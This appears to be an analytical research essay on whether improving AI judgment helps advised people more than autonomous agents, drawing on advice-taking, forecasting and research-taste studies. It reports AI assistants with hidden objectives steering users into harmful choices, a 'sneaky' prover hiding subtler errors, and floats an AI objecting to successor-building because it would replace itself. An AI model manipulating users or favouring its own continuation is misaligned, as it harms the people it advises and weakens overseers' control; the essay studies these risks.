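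People with higher ratings did better when working with the AI, but the ratings didn't reliably predict how well they did alone. The difference between the two conditions was only just distinguishable from zero, though a narrower measure of theory of mind gave a clearer result. The same person also tended to get better replies on questions where their messages took more account of the chatbot's position. Since the ratings come from the messages, part of the effect may just be that a well-specified question gets a better answer.

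The study measured how well people understood the AI, so it doesn't show that an AI that understood people better would give better advice. Riedl and Weidmann think it might. They say people currently adapt to the AI while the AI hardly adapts to them, and they recommend training models to respond to what users know. In most cases where people were still worse off with the more accurate of the two chatbots, its advice was correct, so more accuracy wouldn't have helped.

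An obvious reply to the fungibility argument is that negotiators and fraudsters also need to understand their listeners, as does the campaign that wants to discourage its opponent's voters. An AI that can tell which part of an explanation has confused someone can clear up the confusion or exploit it. Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover that learned to do both. As its helpful solutions became easier to check, the mistakes in its sneaky ones became subtler. People also got worse at spotting those mistakes, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

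A hidden objective can be enough to make an AI assistant act against its user's interests. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed imaginary dilemmas with one of three AI assistants. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones, such as withdrawing or blaming oneself in a personal conflict. One assistant worked for the user's benefit, another had a hidden objective to steer the user towards a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of objective plus a set of established psychological tactics.

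In the emotional dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral assistant, 42.3% with the one given only a hidden objective, and 41.5% with the one also given the tactics. Users found the first two almost equally helpful, at 87% and 86%. The choices were hypothetical, and people might be more careful with real ones. Even so, once the assistant had a hidden objective, its ordinary ability to hold a helpful conversation was enough to steer people without special tactics.

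### Informing or steering

The table shows where each part of good advice belongs once its other uses count.

| Part of good advice | Who needs it | A use outside advising |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Any decision-maker | Trading bonds |
| Learning what the person values | Anything that serves a person | Booking the traveller's hotel |
| Noticing missing information | Any decision-maker, or anything that serves a person if only that person has it | Checking a contract before signing it |
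| Reasons the person can check | Anything that needs someone else's agreement | Applying for a loan |
| Advice the person can carry out | Anything that works through others | Directing warehouse staff |
| Correcting the person's errors | Anything that gains from knowing those errors | Setting traps for an opponent |
| Leaving the decision with the person | Only an adviser | None |

None of the abilities in the table is useful only for advising, but some are useful only for dealing with others. Explaining a recommendation to a manager, or knowing which mistakes the manager tends to make, won't help a program that trades bonds or fixes software alone. Improving these skills therefore gives advisers an advantage over agents that work alone, but not over agents that persuade, negotiate or manage, and an agent with large strategic aims would have to do all three.

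Leaving the decision with the person is a skill that only an adviser needs. It means the person's choice should depend on their own values. Suppose two factory managers face the same 6% risk of a supply failure. An uncovered failure would cost one of them 100 and the other 300, so the first shouldn't book a backup and the second should. If an adviser tells both that booking makes sense only when a failure would cost more than about 157, they will make different choices, and both will be right. An adviser working for the backup supplier might instead frighten both into booking by describing last year's shutdown in detail.

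Researchers could test for steering by having an adviser help users who have the same problem but different stakes, then measuring whether the users' choices differ as they should. An adviser that gets everyone to choose the same thing is steering at least some of them. Even a well-meaning developer can produce such an adviser, because training it only for good outcomes also rewards it for steering people who would otherwise choose badly.

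The adviser must be able to pass such a test. It has to predict that the story of the shutdown would make a 6% risk feel like a certainty, and that the bare figure might make it feel like no risk at all. But the supplier's adviser needs the same predictions and uses them for a different purpose. Given the fungibility argument, the main thing specific to advising a person is therefore the aim of informing people without steering them.

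This is good news for differential development, because training a model to have that aim doesn't make any agent a better planner. But the aim is easier to replace than an ability. The prover in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment switched between helping and misleading depending on the role its instructions gave it. If an adviser is as easy to redirect, its aim will protect users only while someone they can trust controls its instructions and its weights.

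## Who gains more from the same improvement in judgment

Even an honest adviser may help people less than the same model helps an agent. Whether agents gain at least as much as advised people, which is claim (c), depends on how much of the improvement carries over into each decision, how many decisions it affects, and what is at stake in them.

### How much of a better estimate reaches the decision

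Suppose a city engineer and an AI adviser each estimate how many weeks a bridge repair will take. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent. The error variance, or average squared error, is 100 for the engineer and 25 for the adviser. The engineer's final estimate is a weighted average that gives the advice a weight of w, so its error variance is

(1 − w)² · 100 + w² · 25.

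If w is 0.3, this comes to 51.25. If a developer halves the adviser's variance to 12.5, the engineer's falls to about 50.1, a gain of 1.1. An agent that schedules the repair from its own estimate gains the full 12.5. The engineer gains so little because w², which is only 0.09, multiplies any reduction in the adviser's variance.

The engineer would do best to weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance. The advice would then get a weight of 0.8 before the improvement and 0.89 after it.

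| Who decides | Variance before | Variance after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, weight of 0.3 on advice | 51.25 | 50.1 | 1.1 |
| Engineer, weight of 0.5 on advice | 31.25 | 28.1 | 3.1 |
| Engineer, ideal weights | 20 | 11.1 | 8.9 |
| Agent, own estimate only | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Even with ideal weights, the engineer gains less than the agent. But the engineer's final estimate is better than the agent's, because the engineer has information the model lacks.

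Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 would cut the engineer's variance by 20 even if the adviser did not improve, but it would not help the agent. If the engineer notices that the adviser has improved and raises the weight to 0.5 in response, the total gain is 23.1, almost twice the agent's. The example therefore supports (c) only if people's trust stays roughly constant as the advice improves.

### Experiments on taking advice

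People often give advice too little weight, which Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call "egocentric discounting". Soll and Larrick say people typically move about 30% of the way towards an adviser's estimate, the weight used in the example. According to *Seeking advice*, the most consistent finding in this research is that people underweight others' estimates, although averaging those estimates with their own usually works best. Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), who reviewed the field in *Advice taking and decision-making*, and later reviewers agree that discounting generally reduces accuracy but is poorly understood.

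People may give an adviser's opinion less weight than their own because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. If so, an adviser that gives reasons people can check could help them more than one that is merely more accurate. Yaniv and Kleinberger also studied how advisers build a reputation, and a good reputation could increase that weight over time.

Discounting advice may also be sensible. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* points out that experiment participants also live in a world where trusting too easily can have very bad consequences. An official who suspects that a supplier controls the adviser has good reason to give its advice little weight.

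Recent experiments with AI advice give a wide range of weights. In Liu and Sinchaisri's *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts about running a city, saw a recommendation and then revised their forecasts. On average, they moved 38% of the way towards advice labelled as coming from their organisation's AI, 41% for a personal AI and 44% for a human expert. When the researchers fitted one weight per source across all rounds, which gives large disagreements more influence, they got 0.65 for the organisation's AI and 0.55 for each of the other two. In the bridge example, the engineer would gain 1.8 with a weight of 0.38 and 5.3 with a weight of 0.65, both well short of the agent's 12.5.

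Improving one AI adviser would have even less effect if people also had advice from a second. When people saw recommendations from both their organisation's AI and a personal AI, the fitted weights were 0.37 for the organisation's AI and 0.28 for the personal one, with the rest on their own forecast.

People can like an adviser without changing their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), AI advisers shared more facts than human ones and justified their recommendations more often. Yet people who talked to either kind donated about the same as people who received no advice. Donations depend heavily on values, so there may have been few mistakes for an adviser to correct. The physicians who used CORA, by contrast, received most of the possible gain.

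The example also favors the agent by assuming that it makes perfect use of its estimate. An agent that gets its forecasts from a separate model also has to take advice, and it can do this badly. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), advice that contradicted a language model's answer changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice changed it by close to the right amount. People tend to adjust too little to advice, and this model adjusted too much when contradicted, so neither would get the full benefit of a better adviser.

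### Many small decisions and a few large ones

Agents tend to make more decisions than people do. If a task has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes the task with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. At 99% per step, that probability rises to 37%. The same improvement adds only one percentage point to the chance of getting a single decision right.

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that one mistake ruins the task. If the agent notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, the same improvement in judgment raises its success rate only from 82% to 90%. A person who asked for advice at all 100 steps and always followed it would benefit as much as the agent, but few people would ask 100 times. If the person's decisions improved by only 30% as much as the advice did, their success rate would rise from 13% to just 18%.

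The effect should grow as agents take on longer tasks. The length of the software tasks that models can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In March 2024, Anthropic's best model could do tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later its best model could do tasks that take a person about 12 hours.

Yet one decision can matter more than millions of others. Suppose a finance minister has to decide whether to rescue a bank, with $10 billion at stake. Advice that is one percentage point more likely to be right is worth an extra $100 million on average if the minister always follows it, and $30 million if only 30% of the improvement reaches the minister's decision. An agent that places orders with $100 at stake in each gains an average of $1 per order from the same improvement, so it would have to place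 30 million orders to match the $30 million.

The minister has legal authority that no agent holds. Even AI companies seem to keep their largest decisions for people. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment by the evaluation group METR of agents inside four leading AI companies. The assessment found no evidence that any of the companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

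This is the best argument against (c), but people have more reason to give agents authority as the agents' judgment improves. An adviser also has no track record on rare decisions, so a minister may reasonably hesitate to follow a better forecast when it would be most useful.

### Research taste

*Research taste* is the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the results. AI with better research taste could help human scientists make discoveries and could also speed up the development of more capable agents.

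*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this skill separately from coding. A model receives one of eight AI research problems, designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. If the best human expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a result that the model reaches in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

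The same study compared directing experiments with running them. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when it only described experiments for another copy of itself to run, and 0.80 when it wrote and ran the code too. The margins of error are wide, but its taste seems to have been worth about as much in either role. However, the copy that ran the experiments was unusually obedient, and a human researcher would overrule some of the suggestions.

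These problems had clear scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two models on four of the tasks, the models' multipliers fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from random variation between runs.

Models are weaker at choosing what to study. Kanke gave six models recent papers on language processing and had them propose and rank small experiments. A separate system then attempted every experiment. AI auditors and novelty judges rated 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new. A model's top-ranked proposal was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But choosing the proposal that the model had written first did almost as well.

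*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with what research communities went on to do. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching the communities' ideas. That measure penalises good ideas that nobody else had, but in blind reviews experts also rated the AI proposals below real papers, especially on their chances of success.

A test at Anthropic suggests that models are getting better at the choices within a project. The company picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had models propose a next step. Another model, which could see how each session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic chose only moments when people had gone wrong, so the result doesn't show that models have better judgment overall. But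 advice could have helped at those moments, and an agent working alone would face the same choices.

### Training research taste

Developers can train this skill on past results, much as they train forecasting on resolved questions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) describes a dataset of 11,488 pairs of research ideas, each labelled with the idea that scored better on a benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on most of these pairs picked the better idea in 77.1% of new pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A scientist who has time to pursue only one of two ideas could use this model to choose between them. Mule and colleagues also recommend it for filtering the hundreds of ideas that an autonomous research system can generate.

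*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to predict which of two papers from the same field and period received more citations. Training on about 720,000 pairs raised one model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%. Tong and colleagues then used a model trained this way as a judge to train another model to propose research ideas. Each proposal earned a reward for every rival proposal the judge ranked below it, and the trained model's ideas did better than those from the untrained version. Citations partly measure popularity, so this may have trained the second model to propose fashionable ideas. But the method shows how a developer can use better judgment of existing ideas to train a system that produces new ones.

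Two further projects put such judgment inside agents. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict what a machine learning program will output without running it. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of new programs, against 41.1% for much larger models without the training. Calibration saves an agent computing time, because the agent can use the predictions to compare several programs and run one only when the model's confidence is low.

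*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent gains from better choices. At each step, the research agent wrote 15 candidate programs, and a language model chose which to run. The agent took about 15 hours to reach the result it usually reached in 24. Foster and colleagues didn't train the language model, so the agent benefited just from having a model choose among its candidates.

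None of these projects measured how much human researchers gain from the same models. For well-defined experiments, (c) probably holds, since an agent can use the judge at every step and always follow it. People still choose which problems to work on, so an adviser that was good at this would mainly help them for now.

Gains in research taste could also compound. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing model of AI progress, the model's probability that improving taste alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this extrapolation naive, and it assumes that taste improves as fast in large-scale AI research as it did on their eight tasks. If it is even roughly right, better research taste would quickly give agents many other abilities too.

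### Whether a gain for agents is a loss for people

People may also benefit when the agents around them have better judgment. Johnson and colleagues argue that wiser AI would be safer. Most current AI risks come from systems that do their jobs badly, such as a clumsy surgical robot or a program that gives incompetent tax advice. An agent that knows the limits of its abilities can anticipate such failures and recognise when a situation is becoming risky.

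Johnson and colleagues extend the argument to very powerful AI. Nobody can write down a goal that covers every situation, so people rely on common sense to fill in what an instruction leaves out. They would therefore teach AI good ways of reasoning instead of trying to give it the "right" values. One example is a bias toward inaction, which means not taking an action that risks harm according to any of several human norms, even when those norms conflict. They also want institutions such as governments and markets to constrain AI agents, as they constrain people.

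The argument that better judgment makes agents safer is strong for accidents but weak for agents with harmful aims. To use invented figures, suppose better judgment halves the chance that a well-meaning agent causes an accident, from 4% to 2%, but doubles the chance that an agent with harmful aims succeeds, from 10% to 20%. If each success does 1,000 times as much harm as an accident, better judgment does more harm than good once more than about one agent in 5,000 has harmful aims. Anyone who makes the argument therefore needs some view of how common and how dangerous such agents will be.

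Most theories of wisdom include concern for others, which would rule out harmful aims by definition. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this concern may often benefit even a selfish person, who has to deal with the same people again and protect a reputation. That reason doesn't apply to an agent powerful enough not to need anyone's cooperation. Better forecasting doesn't create a bias toward inaction, so developers would have to train that bias separately. A company might avoid doing so if its customers preferred an agent that got more done.

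Johnson and colleagues also point out that a system trained with rewards for its answers could learn to copy a wise person's decisions without reasoning wisely. Such a system might fail in a situation unlike any in its training. They propose rewarding a system only when both its answer and its choice of strategy are right, but this requires developers to find out which strategy it actually used.

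### Advice against racing ahead

Leong hopes that good advice would make reckless people more careful, and some people who work on improving AI reasoning have a similar hope for the whole AI industry. They expect that an AI with good judgment would recognise a race to build self-improving AI as dangerous and advise against it. If governments and companies trusted its advice, they could agree to slow down. The AI might also have its own reason to object, since any model that helps build a successor is helping to replace itself.

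Advisers face several obstacles. A company that profits from faster progress has a motive to train its models not to give such warnings. Models also adapt to their users. In the donation experiment, the AI advisers' views moved towards those of their users, so an executive who wants to race may hear more agreement than an official who doesn't. And if only the cautious companies take the advice, they fall behind the others.

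Lack of knowledge may not be the main problem. Anthropic writes that AI able to build its own successor might increase the risk of humans losing control, and the same essay describes how the company is handing more of AI development to its models. A company can understand a danger and still fear what its competitors will do. Better advice could help competitors work out an agreement that each side can verify, but giving such advice is harder than issuing a warning.

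It also requires strategic judgment, for which developers have little training data. A method for training it from very few examples might make AI more capable in many other areas too. Leong raised much the same worry about training for wisdom.

### Timing and access

Differential development could still help people even if agents eventually gain more, because a government with a reliable adviser could make rules for powerful agents before anyone builds them. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that the order in which capabilities arrive may matter a lot if AI progress is very fast, and recommends investing early in tools that help people work out what is true.

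If the same skill serves both advisers and agents, people get a head start only while agents lack something else, such as reliable execution, which companies are working hard to supply. People also lose part of that head start while they learn to trust the adviser. In Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment, participants sometimes had to type a code to see the personal AI's advice. They got the advice in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten, and 20 of the 69 never got it. They were playing a game for a university course and might have tried harder with more at stake. Software can fetch a forecast every time, so making advice easier to reach helps people without helping agents.

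Getting people to rely on advice is useful only if the advice is good. Suppose the engineer with an error variance of 100 gives a weight of 0.8 to an adviser with a variance of 400. The final variance is 260, compared with 100 for the engineer alone. Forethought worries that a mediocre tool could win people's trust early and keep it by recommending itself over better ones. To reduce this risk, it suggests making tools open to inspection and having independent organisations test them.

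Who benefits also depends on who has access. Forethought expects that once AI does much of the work of building these tools, anyone willing to spend enough on computing will be able to produce strong ones quickly. The owner of the best forecaster could use it to win in markets or politics, then use the gains to stay ahead. In that case an adviser can help one group at the expense of everyone else, with no autonomous agent involved. Opening the forecaster to the public would reduce the owner's advantage, but it would also let anyone use it in an agent.
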